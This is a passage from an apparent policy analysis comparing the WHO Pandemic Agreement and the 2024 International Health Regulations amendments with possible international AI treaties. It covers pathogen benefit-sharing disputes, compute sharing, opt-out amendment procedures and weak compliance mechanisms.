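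AI negotiators would face the same obstacle if they promised access to advanced models, since private companies own most of these models. They would also have a reason for caution that vaccine negotiators mostly lacked, because people could misuse a powerful model to cause harm.

### Fading attention

The zero draft appeared three months before the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over, so governments did most of the detailed bargaining after the crisis ended. CIVICUS Lens' *Pandemic Agreement*, from an international alliance of civil society groups, argues that support was strongest just after the emergency and governments then turned to other matters. Cousin and Matute also report that senior politicians gave the talks little attention, and they mention the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

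Fading attention is the cause with the weakest evidence, because it rests on observers' impressions. It also doesn't fit the timing well, since states reached agreement in 2025, when the pandemic was even further in the past. It may have hurt mainly by leaving diplomats without instructions to compromise. Opponents were still paying attention, and in May 2024 all 49 Republican senators in the United States asked President Biden to withdraw support for both the Pandemic Agreement and the International Health Regulations amendments.

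Negotiations prompted by a single AI disaster could lose momentum in the same way. Without such a disaster, interest in a treaty could grow during the talks as AI advances. That would not necessarily make agreement easier, because companies and rival governments would also see more at stake.

### What ended the deadlock

Several participants partly credit the final compromise to the United States' withdrawal from the WHO, which President Trump announced on 20 January 2025. Amprou said that "we could feel that member states wanted to preserve the WHO", and that this helped them to compromise at the end. Umej Bhatia, Singapore's ambassador, thanked "the president of a very big power" for pushing delegates to reach agreement. Cousin and Matute write that the prospect of withdrawal first demoralized delegates and only later motivated them.

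The people recalling these events had an interest in presenting the result as a victory for cooperation, but their accounts agree with one another and with the dates, since states settled in three months disputes that had remained open for three years. Other things had changed too. Bhatia credited Amprou with bringing trust to the talks, and delegates had learned to bargain informally. The main conflict also outlasted the departure, since the last dispute was between the EU and developing countries.

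AI negotiators could hardly count on the same effect. A pandemic treaty can still work to some extent without the United States, but a treaty to limit the most powerful AI systems probably could not.

States also reached agreement by postponing decisions. The treaty creates a supply network for health products, a financial mechanism and a mechanism to support implementation, but leaves the details for later. The largest omission is the PABS annex. In April 2024, a draft that left the details of PABS to a future working group outraged developing countries. A year later they accepted a similar delay, but this time the treaty included the 20 per cent target and would not open for signature until the annex was adopted.

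## Why is the Agreement still not open for signature, and would an AI treaty face the same dispute?

The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). The annex is late mainly because countries disagree about whether companies should have to sign a contract before they receive samples of a dangerous pathogen or data about it. Poorer countries want this requirement, but the European Union opposes such conditions and wants to keep the data open.

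An AI treaty open to every country would probably face a similar dispute, because most countries would want something in return for accepting limits. A treaty among only the countries that build the most advanced models could start without such an exchange. The comparisons between the annex and AI are inferences.

### The bargain in Article 12

Article 12 of the Agreement sets out the exchange in outline and leaves the details to the annex. In the adopted text, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces, the exchange has five parts:

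- A country finds a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and shares samples and the genetic sequence through a system that the WHO coordinates.
- Scientists and companies use them to develop vaccines, tests and drugs.
- Manufacturers that take part in the system sign legally binding contracts with the WHO.
- In a pandemic emergency, each of these manufacturers gives the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production against that pathogen. It donates at least 10 per cent of production and reserves the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices.
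- The products go to countries according to health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

If a participating company makes 100 million doses of a vaccine in a month, the target for the WHO is 20 million. The company donates at least 10 million of these and reserves the remainder for the WHO at an affordable price, which leaves 80 million for its other customers. Only the 10 million donation is a firm minimum, because the text allows flexibility on the rest depending on each manufacturer's nature and capacity.

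The percentages apply to participating manufacturers' production, not to world production. If manufacturers worldwide make 500 million doses a month and participants make 300 million of them, the WHO's target is 60 million doses, or 12 per cent of the total. A footnote leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex, so nobody yet knows what share of world production the 20 per cent will amount to.

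The promises are vaguer for a public health emergency of international concern that is not a pandemic. The annex must include "options regarding access" to products, with no percentage specified. Technology transfer and licences for manufacturers in developing countries also appear only as options. The annex must also provide for annual payments, but Article 12 gives no amount.

Article 12 does not settle whether companies must sign the contracts before they get the samples and data. It puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing", and requires the system to address both traceability and open access to data. These two aims conflict to some extent, because it is hard to trace who has used a genetic sequence if anyone can download it without registering. All parts of the system must also start at the same time, so countries cannot begin sharing pathogens under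 it while they are still arguing about vaccines.

The main suppliers of pathogens would mostly not be the countries that profit from them. In *The New WHO Pandemic Treaty and Global Health Governance*, the American health law specialists Halabi and Gostin expect biodiverse countries near the equator, such as Brazil, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to contribute most of the pathogens. Companies in the United States, the EU and Japan are best placed to develop products from them.

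### The annex talks since 2025

The resolution that adopted the Agreement also created the working group. Under the terms WHO published, the group had to meet by 15 July 2025 and submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2026. In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries proposed draft standard contracts for manufacturers. The two sides still had major disagreements the following spring, and on 1 May 2026, at the end of the group's sixth meeting, WHO announced that they had agreed they needed more time.

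All member states supported the extension to May 2027 when the Assembly discussed it, and several said they expected to finish by the end of 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'*. Colombia asked for open sessions and a step-by-step approach to agreeing the text. It had earlier suggested voting on the contentious points, but a vote could not make the countries with large manufacturers ratify the result.

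The working group met again in July, in September and from 2 to 13 November. Before the November meeting, the UN General Assembly called for the talks to conclude. Anne-Claire Amprou, who co-chaired the last stage of the main negotiations, returned as the proposed co-chair (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The November meeting ended without an annex, although WHO reported progress.

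*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what remains unresolved. It was written after the September meeting for Third World Network, a non-profit that supports the developing countries' position. Delegates had agreed in principle to define "pathogens with pandemic potential" through both a list of known pathogens and a set of criteria for new ones, but they disagreed about whether the definition should be "comprised of" these two groups or "including" them. Most developed countries prefer "including", which would leave room for pathogens outside both groups. Many developing countries prefer "comprised of" because it would limit what they have to share.

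Countries also disagreed about pathogens that can cause an international emergency but not a pandemic. Some developed countries wanted access to them without promising to supply products in such an emergency. One delegate from a developing country replied that his side cannot accept a duty to share pathogens if governments object to sharing benefits at an early stage.

Delegates broadly agreed on what should happen after a country detects a pathogen. The country would identify it, assess the risk, notify the WHO, and make samples and sequences available through designated institutions, with permanent identifiers attached to both. But delegates had not agreed to make any of these steps legally binding. Many developed countries want notification within 24 hours of identification, and the EU wants to stop governments from keeping quiet about a pathogen on the grounds that it poses no active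 risk. Other countries want to assess the risk before they notify anyone, arguing that scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody.

Governments also have to decide which laboratories will handle samples, which databases will hold sequences, who will sit on the system's advisory group and whom that group will report to. The choice of database largely determines whether users can be required to sign a contract before they get access.

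### What the two sides want

The African countries have proposed a "federated model", in which samples and data would stay with countries or regional centres. To get them, a manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement with the centre and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Developing countries also want manufacturers to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their products to other producers.

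Developing countries mainly want certainty, because after their experience with COVID-19 vaccines they do not want to rely on donations again. Indonesia's delegate answered the charge that this is too transactional by saying that there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Namibia told the Assembly in May that if the duty to share pathogens reads "shall" and the duty to share benefits reads "options", governments will have written inequity into international law. Governments had already adopted some of the wording Namibia objected to, since Article 12 uses "options" for everything outside a pandemic emergency.

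The EU prefers what it calls a hybrid model, with open databases and several routes to access. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told members of the European Parliament in September 2026 that the whole Agreement "is kept hostage by this annex". The EU had argued at the Assembly that the system must encourage research and that private companies must be willing to use it. Their willingness matters because the 20 per cent target will achieve little if few manufacturers choose to participate.

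Wealthy countries also argue that conditions on data would slow science. Chinese scientists uploaded the genome of the new coronavirus to a public database in January 2020, and David Reddy, who heads the international pharmaceutical industry federation, told Lambert that this early access helped companies develop vaccines quickly. Researchers without a commercial interest have a similar concern. To find out how a virus enters human cells, they have to combine its genetic data with data on human proteins, which is harder if the viral data are in a closed database.

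Both sides can cite COVID-19. Open data sped up the vaccines, but sharing data early did not get vaccines to poorer countries early. Wealthy governments have already accepted the 20 per cent target for participating manufacturers, but not the requirement that a company promise its share before it can see the data.

### Leverage through access or through markets

James Love, the director of Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), thinks developing countries are relying on the wrong kind of leverage. In September 2026, he told delegates that control over samples and data gives little reliable power over manufacturers, because countries do not share them exclusively and companies can find other sources (Love 2026, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). He added that conditions on information obstruct scientific collaboration and that tracking each use of a sequence may be technically impractical.

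KEI proposes attaching the conditions to the product instead. Scientists and companies could use the data freely, but a company that wanted to sell the resulting vaccine in a participating country would first have to sign a contract guaranteeing a degree of equity. Regulators would only have to check that the company had signed, not prove where it got the sequence. KEI compares this to the new high seas treaty, under which governments enforce benefit-sharing and a company's duty to share benefits begins when it files a patent, or registers or sells a product.

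Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network defends tying the terms to access. Shashikant told Lambert that poorer countries lose their bargaining power if companies receive the data without accepting terms, and that a company the WHO approaches five years later "can just say no". That is a good objection to a system in which companies can choose later whether to sign. It is less effective against KEI's proposal, because a company that refused could not sell its product in the participating countries.

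In November, Pakistan made a different reply on behalf of the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. It said that "availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access", and argued that countries will share pathogens quickly when they can see what they will get in return. This reply answers Love better because it addresses the motives of the countries that supply the pathogens. Even if a company could get a virus elsewhere, the world would lose time if the country where the outbreak began held back its samples.

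Love's point about alternative sources is strongest for genetic sequences, which anyone can copy once they are public. The United States, which is outside the talks, is also signing agreements with individual countries to provide health aid in exchange for pathogen data. Those agreements could give some companies another way to get the data.

The market approach also has weaknesses. A regulator that refuses to approve a vaccine during a pandemic harms its own population, so the threat is hard to carry out unless companies have signed beforehand. The largest markets are also in wealthy countries, so developing countries would have to trust those governments to enforce the rule against their own manufacturers. Distrust of those governments is a large part of why developing countries want contracts.

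The WHO's framework for sharing influenza viruses offers some evidence on the access approach. Companies that take samples must pay half of the operating costs. Halabi and Gostin report that the framework's secretariat has struggled to collect the money because companies often dispute how much they owe, and that no influenza pandemic has yet tested the promises to share products. So a contract at the point of access does not guarantee payment. They would place heavier duties on the governments that host the companies, and these duties could be combined with either approach. Love's wording also leaves room for a combination, since he objects to a system that depends "exclusively" on tracing samples.

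### Whether an AI treaty needs an exchange

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known treaty that trades access for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the treaty supports their access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could offer computing power, or a share of the benefits of advanced AI, to states that agree not to train dangerous systems.

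Governments discussed both halves of such a bargain at the Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Participants proposed giving countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The Finnish government's account, given in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, also pairs control of advanced models with sharing benefits more evenly.

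Neither account makes access to the shared chips conditional on accepting limits on AI development. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. On that view, access to computing power is part of safety, rather than something countries receive in exchange for accepting limits.

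Other proposals for sharing computing power also treat it mostly as development aid. The transcript of IGF's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), a UN forum session that considered a global alliance to widen access, records one speaker's estimate that only about 30 countries have significant AI computing power, chiefly the United States and China. Digital Watch's summary, also titled *Bridging the Compute Divide*, lists the lessons that panellists took from Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries: inclusive governance, measures to correct historical inequalities and stable funding. It mentions no duty of restraint on the countries that would benefit.

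*Enhancing global AI governance*, from the think tank CFG, proposes something closer to an exchange. It recommends an international body, open to all countries, that would collect data on who controls computing power and who can use it. A later organization could manage access so that malicious actors, or those with unsafe practices, could not get enough computing power to cause significant damage. Access would then depend on good conduct, though the proposal is mainly meant to keep computing power from dangerous users rather than to reward states for joining a treaty.

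Computing power would be better leverage than pathogen data in one respect. A country that publishes a genetic sequence loses control of it, because anyone can copy it. Chips are physical goods, and the operator of a shared data centre can cut off a user who breaks the rules. Love's objection about alternative sources is therefore weaker while the supply of chips stays concentrated. The objection is much stronger for the models themselves, because anyone can copy a model's weights once the developer publishes them, and a promise of access to that model then gives little leverage in a negotiation.

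Shared computing power could help more countries build the systems that the treaty is meant to limit, and donated vaccines carry no comparable risk. But the risk looks small at the scale discussed in Bridgetown. According to GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* (2026), researchers and developers across Africa have fewer than 1,000 GPUs to train models in local languages, while large companies use clusters with millions. A pool of 10,000 would be more than ten times what those researchers have now, but only 1 per cent of a cluster of one million.

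A pool of that size could persuade many countries to join a treaty, because a country with no advanced AI developers gives up little by promising not to train dangerous models. It would hardly influence the United States or China, which have their own chips. Each would want a credible promise of restraint from the other. A treaty between the two would need a benefit-sharing scheme only once other countries could build dangerous systems, and by then those countries could demand more in return for restraint.

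The market approach could also work for AI. A government could bar a company from selling AI services unless it followed the treaty's safety rules and contributed to shared benefits. Large markets such as the EU would have considerable power over developers abroad. This approach would not constrain a state that developed AI for its own military, or users who downloaded a model from elsewhere.

### The effect of tying signature to the annex

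Most framework conventions take effect before governments settle the hardest questions. The WHO adopted its tobacco convention in 2003, and it entered into force in 2005 (PAHO, *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). The convention's protocol on illicit trade followed in 2012 and took effect in 2018. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, three years before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol with its binding limits on emissions.

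The Pandemic Agreement could have worked the same way. Article 29 allows the parties to add protocols once the treaty is in force, and Article 28 lets some technical annexes take effect after six months for every party that does not object. Governments instead made the PABS system an annex and postponed signature until the annex was ready. As a result, the Agreement's provisions on surveillance, research and local production bind no country, although countries could carry out most of them without a PABS system.

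Developing countries had good reason to want the delay. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so wealthy countries could have ratified the main treaty and stayed out of a PABS protocol. The annex also contains the firmest benefits. Third World Network complains that the rest of the Agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments, especially on technology transfer and access to products. If the treaty had entered into force without the annex, wealthy countries would have had less reason to finish negotiating the annex.

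The history of the Convention on Biological Diversity supports that fear. The convention entered into force in 1993, with the fair sharing of benefits from genetic resources as one of its aims. Governments did not adopt the detailed rules for sharing those benefits, the Nagoya Protocol, until 2010, almost 17 years later.

Tying signature to the annex has kept the developing countries' leverage but has not yet brought them any vaccines or payments. It has probably put less pressure on wealthy countries than its supporters hoped, because those countries can buy vaccines and fund their own surveillance, so they can manage without the Agreement for longer. The link would be more effective if the side resisting the annex badly wanted the rest of the treaty.

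An AI treaty could link benefit-sharing only to the duties that depend on it. Countries have reason to report serious AI incidents and keep an emergency contact point whether or not they receive computing power, so the treaty could open for signature with those duties alone. Limits on training could take effect for a country once it had access to the shared chips. Drafters could also set a date after which the main treaty would open for signature even if the benefit-sharing annex were unfinished. Poorer countries would lose leverage as a result, and they would be more likely to accept such a deadline if wealthy governments had paid for the first regional pools before the talks ended.

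## Why did the 2024 amendments take effect while the Agreement did not?

Governments finished the text of the amendments and then used a procedure that binds any state that does not object. They have not finished the text of the Agreement, which, once finished, will bind only the states that ratify it.

Largely the same governments negotiated the amendments and the Agreement, through the same organization and in overlapping years. So comparing the two shows how much of the difference in outcome comes from the legal route and how much from what governments were trying to agree on.

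### The two timetables

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of changes to the IHR. The Assembly could agree on only a small technical part of it that May, but it opened the rest of the Regulations to revision, and governments submitted more than 300 proposals. They adopted a much shorter set of amendments by consensus on the last day of the 2024 Assembly. The table compares these dates with the Agreement's. Intervals are rounded, and those for unfinished stages are counted up to 5 December 2026.

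| Stage | 2024 amendments | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly opens the talks | May 2022 | 1 December 2021 |
| Assembly adopts the text | 1 June 2024 | 20 May 2025, without the PABS annex |
| Time from opening to adoption | 2 years | Almost 3½ years |
| Period for rejection closes | 19 July 2025 | Does not apply, because states must ratify |
| Entry into force | 19 September 2025 | Not yet |
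| Time from adoption to entry into force | 15½ months | 18½ months so far |
| Total time | 3 years and 4 months | 5 years so far |

The amendments went from the opening of talks to entry into force in slightly less time than governments needed just to adopt the Agreement.

The legal route explains less of this gap than one might expect. The opt-out rule applies only after the Assembly has adopted a text, so it can't explain why governments spent an extra year and a half drafting the Agreement. Ratification hasn't delayed the Agreement yet, because states can't ratify it until the annex is ready. If governments had written the Agreement as a regulation but still required the annex to be ready first, it would also be waiting for the annex.

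The route a text takes into force affects how many states it applies to more than how quickly it takes effect. The WHO's tobacco convention needed forty ratifications and took about 21 months from adoption to entry into force. The 2024 amendments took less time and applied to about 180 states on the first day.

Before adoption, content mattered more. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore (2024) lists pathogen sharing and technology transfer among the contentious subjects in the Agreement talks. The amendments deal with the subjects on that list lightly or not at all. Developing countries could probably accept a modest result on the IHR more easily because they expected to keep bargaining over the rest in the Agreement talks. Negotiators of a single AI treaty would have no second set of talks to move their hardest subject to.

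### What governments changed and what they dropped

The most visible change is the "pandemic emergency", the new top level of alert. It is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease, and it must meet four conditions: the disease is spreading widely in several countries, health systems there cannot cope, social or economic disruption is substantial, and the response requires faster and closer international coordination. For the first three, a high risk is enough.

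This alert also links the two accords, because the Agreement has no alert procedure of its own. Its 20 per cent target for manufacturers would depend on the Director-General declaring a pandemic emergency under the IHR.

Each state must now name a National IHR Authority to coordinate implementation across the government. The 2005 text required only an office for communicating with the WHO.

Developing countries wanted the IHR to help them obtain health products. The amended Article 13 gives most of that work to the WHO, which must assess whether products are available and accessible, and must help countries diversify production. States must support the WHO, but only as far as their national law and available resources allow. Critics object that the WHO Secretariat already does these things. Wealthy countries probably found the article easier to accept because the WHO was already doing this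 work.

Developing countries also asked for a new fund but got a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which is supposed to make existing funding easier to use and help raise more. A new committee of all states parties will discuss how countries implement the Regulations, although the United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger compliance mechanism.

Governments dropped a proposed "early action alert" for events that fall short of an international emergency, along with most of the proposals to limit states' travel and trade restrictions that go beyond the WHO's advice. The Director-General gained only a mediating role in disputes about those restrictions.

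The opt-out rule legally established the new bodies quickly, but governments still had to negotiate how those bodies would operate. Greenup and colleagues explain that the new committee has to agree by consensus on its own terms of reference and on those of the financial mechanism. Third World Network reported that the committee's first meeting would open on 31 August 2026, almost a year after the amendments took effect, and complained that the draft terms could weaken states' oversight.

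### How the opt-out rule worked in practice

Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons, mostly about sovereignty. The other seven needed their parliaments' approval to accept new international obligations, and planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it.

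Germany's constitution requires legislation before the country can accept the amendments, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. The government therefore rejected the amendments, parliament took up a law to approve them, and the WHO later removed Germany from its list of rejecting states. For countries with such a requirement, the opt-out rule works much like ordinary ratification, except that the government first formally rejects the amendments.

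Under this rule, governments that want to stay out must reject the amendments, even if they are leaving the WHO. In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US Department of Health and Human Services noted that the amendments would become binding unless the country rejected them by 19 July, regardless of its withdrawal from the WHO. The department announced the rejection on 18 July.

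A government that does not reject amendments by the deadline can become bound by them before its parliament has finished examining them. This happened in Australia. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, a parliamentary committee's inquiry into the amendments lapsed when the parliamentary term ended. The committee received the amendments again on 29 July 2025, ten days after the deadline for rejection, and held its public hearing on 23 October, a month after they took effect. The 307 submissions included four campaigns that together gathered more than 14,000.

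The deadline was tight because the Assembly had voted in May 2022 to shorten it. Previously, states had 18 months to reject an amendment to the IHR, and it took effect 24 months after the Director-General's notification. The Assembly cut these periods to 10 and 12 months, which was the small technical part of the American package that governments could agree on. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) dates the shorter periods from 31 May 2024, one day before the Assembly adopted the larger set of amendments.

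Under the old periods, the 2024 amendments would have taken effect in September 2026. The shorter periods saved a year, but they may also have led to some of the rejections, because several of the seven governments might have obtained approval if they had had 18 months. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the shorter periods, so the old ones still apply to them.

As a result, states now follow different versions of the same Regulations. *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation Shideed and Barragán Montes gave after Palestine joined the IHR in December 2025, counts 184 states under the fully amended text, nine under the text with the 2022 changes but not the 2024 ones, and four under the text with neither. These numbers can change, because a state can withdraw its rejection and the 2024 amendments were due to take effect for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia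 in September 2026. The count sorts states only by which version of the text applies to them, so the 184 would include any state that accepted the amendments with a reservation.

Under the general law of treaties, two states bound by different versions of a treaty deal with each other under the version both have accepted. This causes less trouble for the IHR than it might, because every version includes the duties to notify the WHO of an outbreak, answer its questions and maintain core capacities. A state that rejected the amendments therefore still has to report outbreaks.

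It is less clear how the new provisions apply to states that rejected the amendments. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, a level these states have not accepted, they would presumably treat it as an ordinary international emergency, since every pandemic emergency is also one. It is also uncertain whether they can sit on the new committee, which the text opens to all states parties.

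### What AI rules made this way would need

The WHO's members already had a standing organization, a constitution that let its assembly adopt rules binding every member that did not opt out, and Regulations that bound nearly every country. A state that rejected the amendments therefore remained bound by an earlier version of the Regulations.

None of this exists for AI, so governments would first have to ratify a treaty in the usual way. If that treaty included an opt-out rule, later amendments could take effect faster. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which is not mainly about catastrophic risk, also requires ratification. LexBlog reports that ten parties, including the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, signed it on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members.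 Such a low threshold lets a treaty enter into force sooner, but with fewer states bound by it.

Governments could instead look for an organization that already has such a power. The WHO would not be suitable, because its power covers only disease and medical products. The World Internet Conference points to the UN agencies for aviation and shipping as models for safety standards, audits and accident investigation. Both agencies can also update technical rules without requiring every state to ratify them again.

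Under the shipping agency's version, most changes to the technical rules of its main ship safety convention take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The tonnage condition protects the states with the largest fleets. An AI treaty could similarly weight objections by computing power, which would reassure the United States and China but give most other countries little influence over the rules.

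Another option is to do without a treaty. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for common technical standards for AI, proposes that large public buyers require a machine-readable file with any AI system they purchase. Cloud companies would build the format into their services, smaller countries would adopt it because designing their own would cost more, and the international standards bodies would approve it last. This might work for documentation that companies need anyway to sell their products, but it would not restrain a government that builds AI for its own use and does not need to sell it.

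### AI proposals with an opt-out rule or adjustable limits

At least one draft AI treaty counts silence as consent to amendments. The draft accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Under *Article XIV*, published on the book's website, a third of the parties must first support considering an amendment. If the treaty's Executive Council then recommends it, the amendment passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

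A state that rejects an amendment under the WHO's rule exempts only itself, whereas one rejection under the AI draft blocks the amendment for everyone. The 2024 health amendments drew eleven rejections and would have failed under the AI draft's rule. There is a good reason for the stricter rule, though. If one country could exempt itself from a tighter limit on AI training, it could keep building the systems that the others had given up, and they would probably not accept the limit either.

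The AI draft's 90 days would be too short for some governments. Seven states could not get the health amendments approved within ten months, so they rejected them to gain time. Under the AI draft, a government in the same position would have to block an amendment it might support. The procedure therefore looks workable only for changes that do not need parliamentary approval, which are unlikely to include changes to a treaty's main duties.

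The draft has a faster procedure for technical matters. The treaty's technical staff could change definitions and methods of implementation with a majority vote of the Executive Council, and no state could opt out. Parliaments would have approved that power when they ratified the treaty.

Scher and colleagues also rely on a small council, which would begin with the United States and China as its only members. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. These limits could change after the agreement took effect, and the draft leaves much of the detail to annexes. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be most flexible if few parties must consent to a change. This is a reasonable way to keep technical limits current, but every other member of the agreement would have to accept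 limits set by two rivals. The WHO's rule is less demanding because each member can refuse a change.

### Would states refuse to create such a power?

States would very likely refuse to give an AI body the power to adopt rules that bind members unless they opt out. The WHO's members gave it that power in the 1940s, for a short list of health subjects. AI matters to military power and economic growth, and some governments, including the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, objected on grounds of sovereignty even to health amendments under which the WHO can still only make recommendations. Some writers in the review by Scholefield and colleagues doubt that states could ratify and implement any AI treaty in the short to medium term, and would rather coordinate existing institutions.

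An opt-out rule is fairly mild, because a government can reject a change it dislikes. Most states accepted the health amendments, and governments have long allowed similar procedures for aircraft and ships. They seem willing to accept such procedures when the subject is technical and refusal is easy. An AI treaty could meet both conditions for matters such as the format of incident reports, the list of events that states must report, or the tests that developers should run.

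The opt-out rule works mainly on governments that have no strong objection but would take years to ratify. Bringing them in quickly would help a reporting network, since an incident could happen in any country that uses AI. The rule does not suit limits on training the most powerful systems, which would achieve little if the states with the largest data centres could refuse them. Those states are also the most likely to read every amendment closely and reject what they dislike. A limit would therefore need the explicit consent of the few states able to build such systems.

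## What do the accords require, and what happens when a state ignores them?

The IHR impose a few firm duties, chiefly to report dangerous outbreaks. The Pandemic Agreement, once in force, will mostly oblige states to make an effort, and each government will largely decide how much effort is enough. Neither accord provides for international inspections or penalties. A state that ignores its duties can expect questions from the WHO and criticism from other governments, but it will face arbitration only if it has agreed to arbitrate.

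Draft AI treaties aimed at catastrophic risk are often much stricter than these accords, because they are written in the expectation that some states will cheat. The studies of health law and treaties below do not discuss AI, so each comparison with AI is an inference.

### Which words bind

In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a legal duty, while "should" expresses a recommendation. The Pandemic Agreement uses "shall" in nearly every article, but negotiators added phrases that leave much of the duty to each government's judgement. The table gives examples from WHO's published text.

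| Subject | What states "shall" do | What qualifies the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention (Article 4) | Develop and carry out plans to prevent and detect outbreaks | "subject to the availability of resources", and taking national circumstances into account |
| Technology transfer (Article 11) | Promote, facilitate or incentivize it | "as appropriate", and only "as mutually agreed" |
| Supply network (Article 13) | Give priority to sharing health products through it | "as appropriate" |
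| Vaccines, tests and drugs bought in a pandemic (Article 14) | "consider setting aside a portion" for countries in difficulty | The duty is only to consider it |
| Finance (Article 18) | "maintain or increase domestic funding" | "as necessary", and subject to national law and available resources |

If a government halved its budget for pandemic preparedness, another state would struggle to prove a breach, because Article 18 sets no minimum and no baseline year. The government could argue that the old budget was larger than necessary, or that it no longer had the money.

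The duty to "consider" is even easier to meet. A rich country that considers reserving vaccines for poorer ones complies even if it decides against doing so. Stockpiling was a major grievance during COVID-19, but the Agreement states only that in a pandemic emergency governments "should" avoid keeping supplies that unnecessarily exceed what they expect to need.

Article 4 is more detailed and lists ten subjects for the national plans, including the spread of disease from animals to people, laboratory safety and routine vaccination. A state would probably be in breach if it had no plan or programme at all, but it could blame a poor one on a lack of resources.

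A few duties come with almost no qualification. Each state must monitor its own preparedness and report periodically on how it carries out the Agreement. Because these duties require states to produce information, other governments could easily see whether a state had met them, but meeting them does not guarantee that the state is any better prepared.

The qualifying phrases serve a legitimate purpose because a poor country cannot promise laboratories it has no money to build. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) connects similar phrases in the 2024 amendments to human rights law. The main treaty on economic and social rights requires a state to make progress as far as its resources allow. On that reading, a wealthy government that did nothing would break the rule, even though nobody could say exactly how much it was required to do. The argument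 would be stronger if a court or committee could decide such cases.

The IHR duty to notify the WHO within 24 hours is much firmer, because neither a lack of resources nor national circumstances excuse a state's failure to comply. Its main weakness is that the 24 hours start only after the state has assessed the event, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. States must also build core capacities within five years, though they can get two more years by submitting a plan and, in exceptional cases, can ask the Director-General for another two.

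The WHO cannot issue orders that make the vague duties more precise, because Article 22 of the Pandemic Agreement denies its Secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national law or policy. The clause addresses critics' fears about national sovereignty. The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of states that have joined the Agreement, can adopt guidelines on prevention, but they are not binding.

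### How the accords check on states

A compliance mechanism is any arrangement for checking whether states keep a treaty and responding when they do not. The two accords contain nine such mechanisms in total.

| Mechanism | What it allows | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| **IHR** | | |
| Reports to the World Health Assembly, which also reviews how the IHR are working | Governments can compare what states say about their own progress | Checking a report on site without the state's consent |
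| WHO requests about a suspected outbreak | The WHO can demand a reply within 24 hours, and can tell other states what it knows if the government declines help | Entering the country uninvited |
| WHO requests about travel and trade restrictions | The WHO can ask for the scientific reasons and ask the state to reconsider | Overruling the restriction |
| Implementation committee | All states parties can exchange experience and discuss finance | Penalizing a state |
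| Dispute settlement | States can negotiate, use mediation or ask the Director-General for help | Arbitration against a state that has not accepted it |
| **Pandemic Agreement** | | |
| Reports to the Conference of the Parties | The public can read what states report, apart from confidential material | Checking a report on site |
| Conference of the Parties | Its members can review the treaty every five years and take decisions to promote implementation | Imposing an amendment on a state that has not accepted it |
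| Implementation mechanism, not yet created | Its members can examine the reports and recommend action or support | Making a binding recommendation |
| Dispute settlement | States can use diplomacy, mediation or conciliation | Arbitration unless both sides agree in writing |

The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) limits the IHR committee to a role that is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and requires it to work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way. The committee needs to meet only once every two years. Because it adopts its terms of reference by consensus, a single state can block a tougher role. The Pandemic Agreement uses much the same language for its own implementation mechanism, which the Conference of the Parties will not consider until its second meeting.

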